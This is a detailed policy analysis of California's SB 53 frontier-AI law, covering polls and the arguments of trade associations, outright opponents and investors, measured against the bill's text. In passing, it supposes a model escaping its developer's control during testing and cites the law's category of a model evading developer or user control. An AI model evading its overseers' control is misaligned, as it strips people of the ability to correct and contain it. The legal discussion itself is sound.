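Critics complained that the early polls described SB 1047 too favorably. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which had published some of those polls, then wrote new questions with Dean Ball, the critic of the bill who had debated it with Calvin. Just over 60 percent of voters polled supported the bill, about two and a half times the share who opposed it, according to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

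Poll wording could also tilt against a bill. The question in *August 2024 California Statewide Survey* (2024) included the claims that SB 1047 could make small startups pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats" and that companies might leave California, but it gave no argument in the bill's favor. Few voters probably knew much about SB 1047, so they were mostly reacting to whichever description they had just read. The poll that both sides worked on is the best of these, but it was still about a stricter bill than SB 53.

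Members of the coalition ran polls on related subjects in 2025. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* found that 59 percent of 1,022 voters opposed the proposed federal ban on state AI laws. A larger share, 70 percent, agreed that Congress should not stop states from regulating because doing so could roll back protections for children, but the wording of that question included a reason to agree.

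Pollsters surveyed 1,400 adults online in April and May for *How Californians Feel About AI* (2025), a report from TechEquity, an ally of the bill's sponsors. They included extra Black, Asian American and Pacific Islander, and "tech-savvy" respondents, and weighted the results to match the state's population. Seventy percent said that AI needed strong laws and that voluntary rules did not go far enough. This supports the general idea behind SB 53, but the statement they agreed with was about making AI "fair", and the bill did not yet contain its safety rules when the poll was taken.

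But when TechEquity asked about particular risks, 64 percent were concerned about deepfakes and 55 percent about lower wages, compared with 34 percent about AI taking control of nuclear weapons. Those answers fit the unions' priorities better than the risks SB 53 addresses. An earlier poll that Encode had promoted seems to suggest the opposite. In AIPI's 2023 *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage*, 71 percent called preventing catastrophes such as biological terrorism and cyberattacks a top priority. Both results can be right, because people may want the government to prevent a disaster they don't often worry about.

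## When did the main business groups turn against the bill, and what did they ask for?

The trade associations CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) bargained over SB 53 more openly than anyone else. None was on record against the bill in April 2025. They came out against it in July, four days after Wiener added the safety and transparency rules, and were still asking for changes the day before the Assembly passed it.

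### Whom the associations represent

CalChamber is a general business lobby. Its lobbyist, Ronak Daylami, said at the July hearing that it represented small and large businesses, according to the CalMatters transcript. TechNet and CCIA represent tech companies. CCIA's members include Google and Meta, which develop frontier models. San Francisco Public Press described TechNet as a group for large companies, including "AI innovators", but didn't name any.

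None of the three named a member in the July hearing or in the letters that committee staff printed. Daylami came closest when she argued against outside audits by saying that nobody understood the technology better than "our own developers". The members did not all agree. One heading in the July letter refers to "competing viewpoints in industry" and urges legislators not to give some companies an advantage over others. The letters are therefore poor evidence of what any single AI company wanted.

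### From no position to "oppose unless amended"

The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff listed opposition to the bill as "None received" for the April hearing. In July, the privacy committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, asked the business witnesses whether they had opposed the Senate's version. Daylami replied that CalChamber had taken no position on it. She said Wiener's office had approached CalChamber before he introduced the bill and had talked with it extensively since.

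CalChamber may have had objections to the bill even though it took no position. Taking no position kept it on good terms with Wiener and left it free to oppose him later. CalChamber also had little reason to fight a bill that included plans for a public computing cluster and protected whistleblowers at the few companies that had spent at least $100 million on computing to train a model.

The 8 July amendments changed that. On 12 July the associations sent Wiener a joint letter, about six pages of which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed. They called their comments initial views and wrote that they could not support the bill as it stood, but expected that amendments could fix it. They did not discuss audits or the revenue threshold because the committee had not yet proposed its own amendments. At the hearing on 16 July, Daylami said CalChamber was "heavily concerned"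 about the audits.

Robert Boykin of TechNet repeated several points from the letter and added that national coordination might suit incident reporting better, because AI incidents can cross state borders and affect several industries. Aodhan Downey of CCIA said only that he agreed with the other two.

### Which models the law should cover

The associations mainly asked for the bill to regulate models according to the risk they pose, not the size of their developer. Under the 8 July text, a company became a "large developer" by training a single model with more than 10^26 operations. Its safety protocol then had to cover all of its foundation models, including small ones, or explain why it had left some out. The associations thought the burden of proof should not fall on the developer. Boykin complained that the state might regulate small, low-risk tools just because a large company had made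 them.

Meanwhile, a company that never trained such a large model had no duties, even if its models were dangerous. The associations gave the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models they considered about as capable as those of the large developers. The committee's staff had put DeepSeek's R1 on their own list of frontier models. The associations reminded Wiener that Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for ignoring smaller models. They also complained that a count of operations does not show what a model can do, and that any fixed number would soon be out of date.

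The complaint about small tools was precise, and Wiener could answer it by covering only models above the threshold, as the final bill does. The broader request was much harder to meet. Before training a model, a company can estimate how much computing it will need, but it cannot be sure what the model can do until after testing, most of which developers do themselves. The associations did not propose a capability test. They suggested that the bill could anticipate future national or international benchmarks, but that would have left its scope uncertain until somebody wrote them.

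It is also a little odd for a lobby with many small-business members to ask the state to regulate small developers. Perhaps the associations did worry about dangerous models from small companies, but the argument was also a convenient way to make any threshold look arbitrary. When Dixon raised the same gap in September, Wiener answered that he did not want to put the same duties on startups as on Google, Meta or OpenAI, according to the CalMatters transcript. He said some people would object that startups did not have the resources.

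The associations also wanted to limit the Attorney General's power to change who was covered. From 2027, the Attorney General could redefine "large developer" by regulation every year, but only to include well-resourced companies at the frontier. If smaller developers turned out to be dangerous, the Attorney General could only report this to the legislature and propose a new law. The associations objected that the bill could therefore adapt to changes in developers' size but not to all the evidence about risk. They also objected to giving "unfettered or unchecked authority" over the law's scope to an office without technical expertise. Their other concern was that the Attorney General would be allowed, but not required, to update the definition every year, and might wait five years. They suggested an annual review by a legislative committee instead, but admitted that it might not be the right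 answer.

The associations exaggerated when they called the Attorney General's power "unfettered." The Attorney General could cover only well-resourced companies, and had to consider federal and international thresholds, hear from academics and industry, and aim for a definition that companies could apply early and outsiders could check. Committee staff also read the text as allowing thresholds based on what models can do, which is close to what the associations wanted. But the associations were writing to legislators, who are usually easy to persuade that the legislature should keep a power for itself.

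### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Besides catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents, the July text had a third term, "dangerous capability", for a model's capacity to do one of four things, such as help create a biological weapon or "assist in a cyberattack".

The associations found the terms "dangerous capability," "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" confusingly similar and asked Wiener to unify them as far as possible. They were right about the first two, because the bill defined catastrophic risk by reference to dangerous capabilities. But the definition of a critical safety incident determined what companies had to report, so Wiener could not simply merge it with the others.

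They also objected that the harm could arise from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". They called this contradictory. It was not, because the phrase lists alternatives, but it was broad. A course of conduct might include thousands of small AI-assisted frauds that together cost $1 billion, and few people would call that a catastrophe. The associations wanted safety protocols to leave out blackmail, theft by deception and cyber threats. Leaving out cyber threats would have removed AI-enabled hacking, one of the main dangers that the governor's experts had named.

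The associations said the most important change to the definitions was to adopt the experts' idea of marginal risk. The experts had advised policymakers to ask whether AI models pose risks beyond those society already accepts from earlier technologies, such as search engines. The associations pointed out that criminals already use ordinary computers for ransomware attacks on critical infrastructure, which can injure and kill people. They wanted the law to deal only with the danger that advanced AI adds.

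Committee staff quoted the same advice and thought the bill already followed it. They believed that each capability on the list had required an expert before frontier models existed. For example, a search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model could guide that person through making one. That is a good reason to regulate frontier models, but the associations read the text more accurately. The July definition didn't require a comparison with existing tools, so a model could "assist in a cyberattack" by telling the attacker something any search engine would find.

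### What companies should publish

The July text required developers to describe their tests, safeguards and cybersecurity "in specific detail". The associations asked Wiener to drop this standard. They feared that a company might feel bound by its published protocol to keep using a safeguard even after finding a better one. They also thought the details would help attackers. They wrote that publishing them would be almost like a bank posting the location of its security cameras, its guards' routines and how often it empties the vault.

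Both arguments were weaker than they sound. The bill let a company change its protocol at any time if it published the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. It also let companies redact whatever they needed to protect their cybersecurity, their trade secrets or public safety, so the bank could have kept its camera locations secret. But a company had to describe what kind of information it had redacted and why, and the associations wanted companies to be able to withhold other confidential or proprietary information.

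They also asked Wiener to eliminate the new transparency report. Developers already publish "model cards", documents that describe a new model and the tests it has been through. The associations thought these should be enough, along with a high-level summary of the tests and any outside involvement. This would have saved companies from publishing much the same information twice. But committee staff noted that the level of detail in model cards varies widely between companies. Accepting them without saying what they must contain would have let each company keep deciding how much to reveal.

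### Fault, other companies' changes and time to fix mistakes

The bill prohibited materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whether or not the company knew they were false. The associations wanted it to cover only statements made "intentionally" or, failing that, intentionally or recklessly. They said they preferred "intentionally" to "knowingly" because it means acting with a purpose, not just being aware of what one is doing. It was reasonable to ask for protection for honest mistakes, but their first choice would also have made it hard to penalize a company that knew its statement was false, unless the state could prove what the company had meant to achieve.

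The associations also asked Wiener to make clear that a model's original developer would not be responsible for changes other companies made to it. Other companies often adapt a model after its release, for example by training it further on their own data (fine-tuning). If the original developer has published the weights, it may be unable to control the modified model or see what it does. The associations wrote that reporting incidents involving models a developer does not control would be infeasible.

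The July text dealt with this only in part. Developers had to describe how they would monitor incidents, but only for models they controlled. The duty to report incidents had no such limit, although it began only when the developer discovered an incident. The bill was also unclear about whether a heavily modified model still counted as the original developer's.

The remaining requests were about enforcement. The associations accepted that 15 days might be a reasonable deadline for incident reports but wanted flexibility, because a company might not know all the facts by then. They asked that companies have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. They also wanted the state to pursue material failures to comply rather than paperwork errors.

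### How fairly they quoted the governor's experts

On several of these points, the associations presented themselves as defenders of the experts' report. In September they quoted a long passage from it on developer size. The experts call generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable" because small companies such as DeepSeek can build influential and risky models, and because a threshold based on size can cover huge companies in other industries that are only trying out AI. The associations cut part of the middle of the passage, marked the cut, and left the page number in their footnote blank.

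The worry about small companies applies to SB 53. Under the September text, a company with less than $500 million in revenue could train a model as powerful as Google's without having to publish a safety framework. But the bill avoids the problem with other industries, because the revenue test matters only for companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large bank experimenting with a chatbot has no duties under the bill. The experts also cautioned specifically against the usual measures of company size "that do not consider the specifics of the AI industry", whereas SB 53 combines revenue with a measure specific to AI. They might still have disliked that combination, but the passage does not show that they rejected it.

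The associations' July letter quoted the report more selectively. It included the experts' advice to use compute only as a first filter but left out the next sentence, which committee staff printed. That sentence says that among measures based on cost, training compute "may still be the most attractive option". A legislator who read only the letter would have thought the experts more hostile to SB 53's threshold than they were. The sponsors had quoted the report just as selectively in their own July letter.

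### What they wanted in September

The associations were friendlier in their second letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed for the 11 September hearing. They thanked Wiener for trying to find common ground, for requiring less detail in safety frameworks and for asking only for summaries in transparency reports. They wrote that the latest amendments had made "meaningful improvements", but they kept their "oppose unless amended" position.

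| Subject | July letter | September letter |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Regulate by risk, not by developer size or computing | The same, now aimed at the $500 million revenue threshold |
| Models that others modify | Do not hold the original developer responsible | The same |
| Confidential information | Less detail, and more grounds for redaction | Do not require companies to disclose it at all |
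| Risks from internal use | Not a separate request | Fewer reports to the state, with better protection |
| Whistleblowers | Guard against abuse, and do not define contractors as employees | Rely on existing law |
| Incident reports | More flexibility on the 15-day deadline | The same |
| Enforcement | 60 days to cure, and a focus on material failures | The same, with smaller penalties for technical errors |
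| Overlapping definitions, the Attorney General's power, the intent standard and model cards | Change all four | No longer raised |

Some of the September complaints did not quite match the bill's text. The associations objected to developers having to send the Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of the risks from internal use, but the bill let a developer propose another reasonable schedule. They also quoted the experts' advice to be careful about disclosing specific vulnerabilities, but that advice was about making information public. The summaries were confidential and exempt from public records requests, and the office had to restrict which of its staff could see them.

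They also wrote that the 15-day deadline left no time for an investigation, although the new text let a developer file a report on time and amend it later. They referred to "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error" as if the maximum penalty were the usual one, but the bill tied the amount to the severity of the violation.

But the business groups had a valid complaint about penalties. The privacy committee's July amendments had capped the fine for a harmless, unknowing violation at $10,000 and given companies 30 days to fix a first such violation. The September text lowered the highest penalties but dropped both protections.

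### The late objection to the whistleblower rules

The associations became more opposed to the bill's whistleblower protections as those protections shrank. The bill already contained whistleblower rules in April, when nobody registered opposition. Under those rules, if an employee showed that speaking up had contributed to a punishment, the company had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Bauer-Kahan remarked at the July hearing that the business groups had not opposed these rules, since they had been in the earlier version.

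By then, the associations had begun to object, but only to the scope of the rules. They wrote that the protections might cover anyone who worked on testing a model or on trust and safety, and that people might abuse them to expose trade secrets or damage a company's reputation. They also did not want the bill to define contractors as employees, because this could cause confusion about workers' legal status elsewhere. They proposed that the bill instead protect both employees and contractors under a new term, "covered person".

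The September text left contractors out of its whistleblower protections, but the associations now objected to having any special rules. They wrote that California's whistleblower law was "already robust" and that rewriting it for one industry would cause confusion.

The groups gave two weak examples of existing whistleblower protection. One was a section of the state's Labor Code that protects employees who report unsafe working conditions, which would be little help to an engineer worried about a model's effect on people outside the company. The other was the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which they said protected employees who report substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, but its whistleblower provisions mainly cover fraud at public companies. In the same passage, they complained that SB 53's phrase "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective to apply, although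 it is almost identical to the wording they had just cited as settled law.

The September text may have given the associations a new reason to object, because it extended the whistleblower protections to frontier developers below the revenue threshold, so more companies would have to comply. But that change cannot explain why they now opposed special rules of any kind. They had probably already studied the whistleblower section while they were taking no position on it. CalChamber had been talking to Wiener's office since before January, and the July letter quotes the section as referring to "critical risk", the Senate version's term, which Wiener had replaced with "catastrophic risk" on 8 July.

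The objection to the whistleblower rules looks more like bargaining. When the bill was small, the rules were not worth opposing publicly. Once the associations opposed the bill for other reasons, they lost nothing by adding another demand. Wiener had already narrowed the rules, so they had some reason to think he might narrow them further.

### Why fewer groups opposed SB 53 than SB 1047

San Francisco Public Press reported that 165 companies and organizations registered opposition to SB 1047 in 2024. In September 2025, the privacy committee's staff listed nine groups against SB 53, up from six in July. Five opposed it outright. CalChamber, TechNet, CCIA and the Insights Association, which represents market researchers, took the position "oppose unless amended".

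The comparison is rough because one association can speak for hundreds of companies and the committee's lists have gaps. The article with the figure of 165 also has errors elsewhere, including in the Assembly's final vote on SB 53. But the difference is too large to be a counting error. After the opponents had spoken in July, Bauer-Kahan told Wiener that the line was shorter than the year before. The names on the list changed too. All nine opponents of SB 53 were associations, with no individual companies listed.

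The best-supported explanation is that SB 53 required much less than SB 1047. In May 2024 an industry coalition opposed SB 1047 outright in its letter *SB 1047 (Wiener) Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The coalition objected that developers would have to determine that a model was safe before starting to train it, and preferred to leave the subject to the federal government. SB 1047 also carried large penalties for harm, whereas Wiener told the July 2025 hearing that SB 53 was "a transparency Bill, not a liability Bill". Although their letter was full of complaints, the three associations wrote that they greatly appreciated how SB 53 approached transparency and liability compared with SB 1047.

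That difference also helps explain why so many ordinary companies lost interest. A startup that builds its product on a large developer's model had reason to fight a bill that might keep the model off the market, but much less reason to care whether the developer published a safety framework. SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to check what their customers were training, and SB 53 does not.

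CalChamber was still as wary of AI bills in general. In August 2025, while Wiener was negotiating over SB 53, it led a coalition that outright opposed a bill by Bauer-Kahan on software that makes decisions about people. The California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025) called that bill a "cost driver" and warned that it would affect businesses of all sizes in every industry. Most of SB 53's duties fell on a few AI developers, so most of CalChamber's members had little reason to join the opposition to it.

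Wiener's early outreach is a weaker explanation. Daylami thanked his staff for it in July and said she understood that he wanted a different process from the year before. The outreach probably helps explain the associations' polite tone and their choice of "oppose unless amended", but it did not stop them from opposing the bill once it contained rules they disliked. Good relations with three associations would have kept a hundred other companies quiet only if the associations had decided not to rally them.

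The experts' report made it harder to reject the idea of a bill outright. Wiener pointed out at the July hearing that one of its authors had been among the most vocal opponents of SB 1047. The associations responded by arguing that SB 53 departed from the report, and in September they asked for a risk-based framework for all frontier models. In effect, they were negotiating over how to regulate frontier AI, whereas the 2024 coalition had wanted California to leave regulation to the federal government. The report explains the change in their arguments better than it explains the drop in their numbers.

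Opponents also had less time. The coalition against SB 1047 was already writing letters in May 2024, more than three months before the legislature passed that bill. The legislature considered SB 53's safety rules for less than ten weeks. Some companies may not have had time to register a position.

Finally, companies may have preferred to lobby in private, since a company that can get a safety bill narrowed through its trade association has little to gain from opposing it under its own name. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that Wiener had held discussions with TechNet, and that tech companies had taken part in the talks that led to the amendments. In September the committee's staff listed 13 ways the bill had been narrowed since July and wrote that the purpose was "to address opposition concerns".

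This would explain why only associations were on the list, but some large developers may also have decided that the bill was not worth fighting because it mostly required what they were already doing. Either way, the short list of opponents is a poor measure of the industry's influence on the text, because the three associations were negotiating for companies that never had to take a position.

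## What did the groups that opposed the bill outright argue?

Five groups on the privacy committee's September list opposed SB 53 outright, unlike CalChamber and its allies, which told Wiener which changes they wanted. A sixth group, the Bay Area Council, spoke against the bill in July.

### The six groups and their letters

Chamber of Progress calls itself a tech industry association that supports policies "to build a more inclusive society". The Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2025), which runs the technology trade show CES, wrote that it represented more than 1,200 American companies, from startups to global enterprises. The two groups' members include Amazon, Google and Meta, according to Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties with AI Bill*.

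The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2025) represents the software industry. Its letter listed 40 members, including OpenAI and Microsoft. Most of the others, such as Dropbox and Docusign, were unlikely to train a model large enough for SB 53 to cover. The remaining three opponents are regional business groups: the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Bay Area Council and the Los Angeles County Business Federation (BizFed).

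The table shows how the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed them in September, compared with its July list.

| Group | July list | September list | What it said publicly about SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Opposed | A letter in July, and a sentence at each hearing |
| Silicon Valley Leadership Group | Opposed | Opposed | Nothing that committee staff quoted |
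| BSA | Absent | Opposed | A letter to the Appropriations Committee, 21 August |
| CTA | Absent | Opposed | A letter to Newsom, 12 August |
| BizFed | Absent | Opposed, marked "UNREG" (presumably "unregistered") | Nothing that committee staff quoted |
| Bay Area Council | Absent | Absent | A sentence at the July hearing |

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, BizFed and the Bay Area Council do not seem to have published letters on SB 53. The best clue to the views of the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Bay Area Council is that both joined a coalition asking Newsom to veto SB 1047, according to Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024). But SB 53 was much narrower, and of the eight signatories that Chamber of Progress named, only those two and Chamber of Progress itself are on record against SB 53. The Bay Area Council's representative expressed "respectful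 opposition at this time", according to the CalMatters transcript. The council did not speak in September, so it may have dropped its opposition by then.

The three remaining letters were all written before the rewrite of 5 September, so none addressed the text that Newsom signed. Chamber of Progress wrote about the 8 July version. CTA and BSA wrote after the privacy committee had added audits and a revenue threshold of $100 million.

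### A threshold that was no longer in the bill

Chamber of Progress criticized SB 53 for using "an arbitrary $100,000,000 compute cost threshold". It wrote that the threshold might cover developers of harmless systems and miss smaller, dangerous models, and that it did not account for the changing cost of computing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed this passage in its July analysis, although the same analysis shows that the bill's threshold was 10^26 operations. The tracking service MultiState had also pointed out in *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* that the new version had no dollar threshold.

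The passage almost certainly came from a letter about an earlier version. AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), an archived copy of the bill, defines a developer as someone who has trained a model with at least $100 million worth of computing at cloud market prices. The Senate Judiciary Committee described the same test in April. Chamber of Progress also wrote that the threshold determined "eligibility for protections". That fits the spring version, in which the threshold decided which companies' employees had whistleblower protection, but makes little sense for the July version, in which it mainly decided who had to publish safety plans.

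CTA made a similar mistake in August, when it complained about "measuring compute capability by cost". It must have known about the July amendments, because it objected to the audits those amendments had added. It may have confused the old cost threshold with the new revenue threshold, which was also $100 million.

The complaint about changing costs was reasonable when the bill used a cost threshold. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more of it, so a model of a given size could stop being covered. A threshold set at a fixed number of operations has the opposite problem, because more companies can afford to reach it each year. The rest of the passage applies to any threshold based on size. Chamber of Progress wanted a threshold based on a model's capabilities, where it is deployed and what it is used for. Like the risk-based approach CalChamber wanted, this would leave companies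 unable to be sure in advance whether the law covered them.

### Regulating uses instead of models

BSA objected mainly that SB 53 regulated a technology rather than its uses. It argued that a foundation model poses different risks when it supports a company that runs critical infrastructure than when it helps someone write an email. It added that a business with in-house experts can guard against those risks far better than someone using a model at home. BSA wanted the legislature to write rules for high-risk uses.

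This argument works well for many harms from AI, such as unfair hiring software, because fairness depends partly on how an employer uses the software, and the employer can check it. It works much less well for the harms SB 53 covers. Someone who wants a model's help with a biological weapon will not follow rules about high-risk uses. If a model escapes its developer's control during testing, there may be no customer to regulate. In both cases, the developer is usually the company best able to reduce the risk beforehand.

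Wiener gave part of this reply in September, when Diane Dixon asked him whether "nefarious" people would obey the law. He said developers can design models to be harder to use for terrible purposes, according to the CalMatters transcript.

BSA also made the bill sound more intrusive than it was. Companies that only used a large developer's model had no duties under the bill, and the developer had to explain how it handled catastrophic risks, not routine uses such as email. BSA called the bill "prescriptive" because developers had to publish ten kinds of information. The bill did require all ten, but it set no technical standards, as Encode and its allies had told the same committee two weeks earlier. BSA also warned of conflicts with the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI but did not name any requirement that conflicted.

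CTA took a harder line than BSA, because its requests would have left the legislature very little to regulate that year. It asked Newsom to veto three bills that regulated uses of AI, even though its praise in the same letter for his 2024 veto of "model-level" regulation suggests that it might have preferred such rules. The bills were AB 1018 on automated decisions about people, SB 7 on managing workers, and SB 503 on health care. CTA had separate objections to each, mostly about broad definitions and cost.

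### Vague definitions

Chamber of Progress and BSA argued that the bill's definition of "catastrophic risk" was too vague. Chamber of Progress wrote that the definition had no clear thresholds and left too much to the judgment of whistleblowers and regulators. It quoted the bill as covering models "materially likely" to cause harm, but that phrase does not appear in the July definition.

BSA doubted that a developer could determine whether a model would, in the bill's words, "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also thought the bill was too broad in counting a model's ability to "assist in" a cyberattack or "evade" control. BSA argued that, together, these definitions gave developers no "measurable threshold" for testing a model.

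The July amendments let each developer set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and required it to publish them and explain how it would test for them. BSA itself quoted a clause that refers to the threshold "as defined in" the developer's own protocol. The amendments did not require developers to measure a model's contribution to a future disaster the way a garage measures a car's emissions, which nobody can do. If a threshold turned out to be unmeasurable, the developer that set it would be responsible.

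The statutory definitions did matter elsewhere, because they affected which incidents a company had to report, which false statements were illegal and how large a penalty could be. An unclear phrase there could hurt a careful company. BSA, CalChamber and CalChamber's allies were right to object to the phrase "assist in" a cyberattack, which is not in the final law. The law still covers a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, but this counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could contribute to harm on the scale the definition requires.

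BSA also pointed out an ambiguity in the requirement that developers report "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". It asked whether this meant only harm above the law's thresholds or included smaller harms, and the September text left the phrase unchanged. If only harm above the thresholds counts, a developer might not have to report that someone had used its model in an attack that killed 20 people.

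Chamber of Progress worried more broadly that companies would prepare for speculative dangers instead of dealing with "actual, demonstrable harms". It also feared that they could face liability for what a model might enable. But the Attorney General could seek penalties only for violations of the bill itself, as Wiener told the July hearing. On the lack of evidence, committee staff quoted the International AI Safety Report, written by a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report warned that early rules might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but also that waiting for stronger evidence might leave society unprepared, a risk Chamber of Progress did not discuss.

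### Accidental access to model weights

BSA's most effective example was a clerical error that briefly gives an employee access to a model's weights. The July amendments counted any "unauthorized access" to weights as a critical safety incident, so the company would have to report the error to the Attorney General even if the employee changed nothing.

On a plain reading, BSA was right. The clause had no exception for harmless mistakes, and it applied to all of a large developer's foundation models, including small ones. This item was not "tightly defined", although Encode and its allies had described the bill's list of incidents that way.

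BSA predicted that companies would file too many reports without making anyone safer. That is plausible, although a harmless mistake can reveal a weakness that a thief might use later. The governor's experts noted that monitoring in other industries collects reports of "near misses" as well as accidents. An exception for harmless errors by a company's own staff would have solved the problem BSA described. BSA's example does not justify the final law's much broader exception, which covers even deliberate thefts that injure nobody.

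BSA also asked when the 15-day deadline for reporting an incident began. A company might first suspect an incident, then have good reason to believe it happened, and only later confirm it. Both the bill and the final law count from "discovering" the incident, so the question remains open, though it matters less now that companies can amend their reports.

BSA also made a weaker complaint about the deadline, that reporting would take people away from dealing with the incident. But a report needed only the date, the reasons the event qualified and "a short and plain statement" of what had happened. New York's legislature had just passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, which gave companies 72 hours to report.

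### The burden on startups

Chamber of Progress wrote that safety protocols would be "a heavy administrative burden" for startups and smaller companies, and would take resources away from innovation. It also claimed that developers would have to plan for "every conceivable misuse scenario", though the bill required them to plan only for catastrophic risks.

Supporters replied that the computing threshold excluded these companies, so SB 53 would put "no burden on smaller companies", as Encode and its allies wrote. In the passages that committee staff printed, Chamber of Progress did not name a startup that would have to comply.

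The reply was a little too simple, because under the 8 July text a startup that had raised a lot of money but earned very little could still have been a "large developer". Committee staff recognized this and proposed the revenue threshold partly to protect startups. The September text gave frontier developers with lower revenue what Wiener called "a more limited obligation". Those duties are light and apply only to companies that train a model using more than 10^26 operations, so the objection fails for nearly all startups.

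In the same letter, Chamber of Progress complained that a size-based threshold might exclude smaller models that posed real risks. This also weakened its case, because covering those models would have brought more small companies under the law.

Chamber of Progress supported only the CalCompute provision of SB 53, a position that dated from the fight over SB 1047. In a letter about that earlier bill, O'Boyle (2024), writing for the group, praised the public computing cluster but concluded that the bill's problems outweighed its benefits.

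### Secrets and existing commitments

All three groups were concerned about what companies would have to publish. BSA wrote that a detailed safety protocol could become "a roadmap for bad actors". CTA thought the timing and scope of transparency reports posed competitive risks, and Chamber of Progress feared that the reports would expose business strategies and security weaknesses.

Wiener answered at both hearings that companies could redact their trade secrets, and the same clause allowed redactions for cybersecurity. BSA did not mention the clause when it warned about a roadmap. Chamber of Progress did, but objected that a company also had to publish the "character and justification" of each redaction, which might itself reveal sensitive information. Chamber of Progress left out the rest of the clause, which required this explanation only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify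 redaction". A company could therefore withhold any part of the explanation that would reveal the secret.

The supporters also pointed to what the companies were already doing. In the letter that committee staff printed in September, Anthropic wrote that it published its safety policy and detailed reports on its models, and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had "adopted similar approaches". Two of BSA's members were already publishing the kind of document that BSA thought attackers might exploit. The July text required "specific detail", which might have meant companies revealing more than they did voluntarily, so BSA's warning had some force at the time. It has much less against the final law, which requires developers only to describe their approach.

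The competitive risk from transparency reports was also small. A report was due when a company released a model, and by then its rivals could try the model. Another provision in the July text posed a more serious risk because it required companies to publish assessments of models they were using internally. Competitors could have learned about unreleased models from these assessments. None of the three groups raised this risk in the publicly available material, though the final law makes the assessments confidential.

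A company can reasonably oppose a law that requires what it already does, because a mistake can lead to a penalty once the practice is mandatory. Chamber of Progress touched on this when it mentioned "legal and reputational risks". But Anthropic thought the law useful because the practices were voluntary, and companies might be tempted to cut back on safety and disclosure to compete as models became more powerful.

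### Federal rules and the threat of leaving

CTA believed that only the federal government should regulate AI models so broadly, and that a patchwork of state laws would hold back useful products. BSA also preferred a single national law, but accepted that states were taking the lead, as they had on consumer privacy.

CTA cited New York's RAISE Act as its example of a bad state law, partly because it would "require problematic 3rd party audits". The audit claim was probably out of date as well. CalChamber's lobbyist had said at the July hearing that the version that passed did not require audits. Committee staff had also said in their July analysis that the act would require them, but left this out in September.

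The concern about a patchwork was still reasonable, since the two states had already chosen different deadlines for reporting incidents. Wiener agreed in September that a single federal rule would be ideal, but said that Congress had never passed even a basic data privacy law and that he did not expect it to act soon. The final law reduces the problem slightly by letting the Office of Emergency Services recognize federal rules that are at least as strict.

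All three groups also warned that AI development might leave California. CTA added that signing any of the five bills in its letter would probably lower California's place in CTA's own ranking of innovation-friendly states. None of the groups offered evidence that a company would leave over SB 53. Wiener told the September hearing that the law applied to companies doing business in California, wherever they were based. A developer that moved to Texas would still have to publish its safety framework unless it also gave up its California customers.

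## What did venture-capital investors do?

Venture-capital firms buy shares in young companies, so a law that makes startups more expensive to run can cost investors money even if it places no duties on them. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and Y Combinator, which funds startups and coaches their founders, led the campaign against SB 1047 in 2024. Neither is on the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 list of SB 53's supporters and opponents.

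### The campaign against SB 1047

Y Combinator wrote an open letter against SB 1047 that more than 140 tech companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. Pluribus News reported that Anjney Midha, a partner at a16z, warned on a podcast that the bill would set a precedent for other states. It also reported that Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which backed the bill, thought the industry had managed to activate a network of AI companies. Venture-capital firms are well placed to do that because they can ask the founders they have funded to speak up. This may partly explain why individual companies registered against SB 1047 and none did against SB 53.

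A16z also replied to Senator Scott Wiener in a letter dated 2 August 2024 (a16z, 2024). The firm rejected his description of it as a fearmonger and wrote that it had over $35 billion in committed capital and investments in nearly 100 AI companies. The table compares a16z's main objections with the final text of SB 53.

| a16z's objection to SB 1047 | SB 53 as it passed |
|---|---|
| Startups that modify a large model are covered, whatever they spend | Most duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
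| Developers must certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury | No such certification |
| Penalties of 10 to 30 percent of a model's computing cost, and possible shutdown orders | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| Developers must hire outside auditors | No audits |
| Rivals could obtain confidential reports through public records requests | Reports to the state are exempt from such requests |
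| A new state agency could change who is covered | Only the legislature can |
| No connection to California is needed | Still no explicit limit to California |

Only the last objection applies to SB 53 as much as it did to SB 1047, which helps explain why a16z had less to complain about in 2025 and focused on the Constitution. This doesn't show that a16z negotiated the changes that weakened the other objections, since several of those changes were in SB 53 from the start.

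### What the investors did about SB 53

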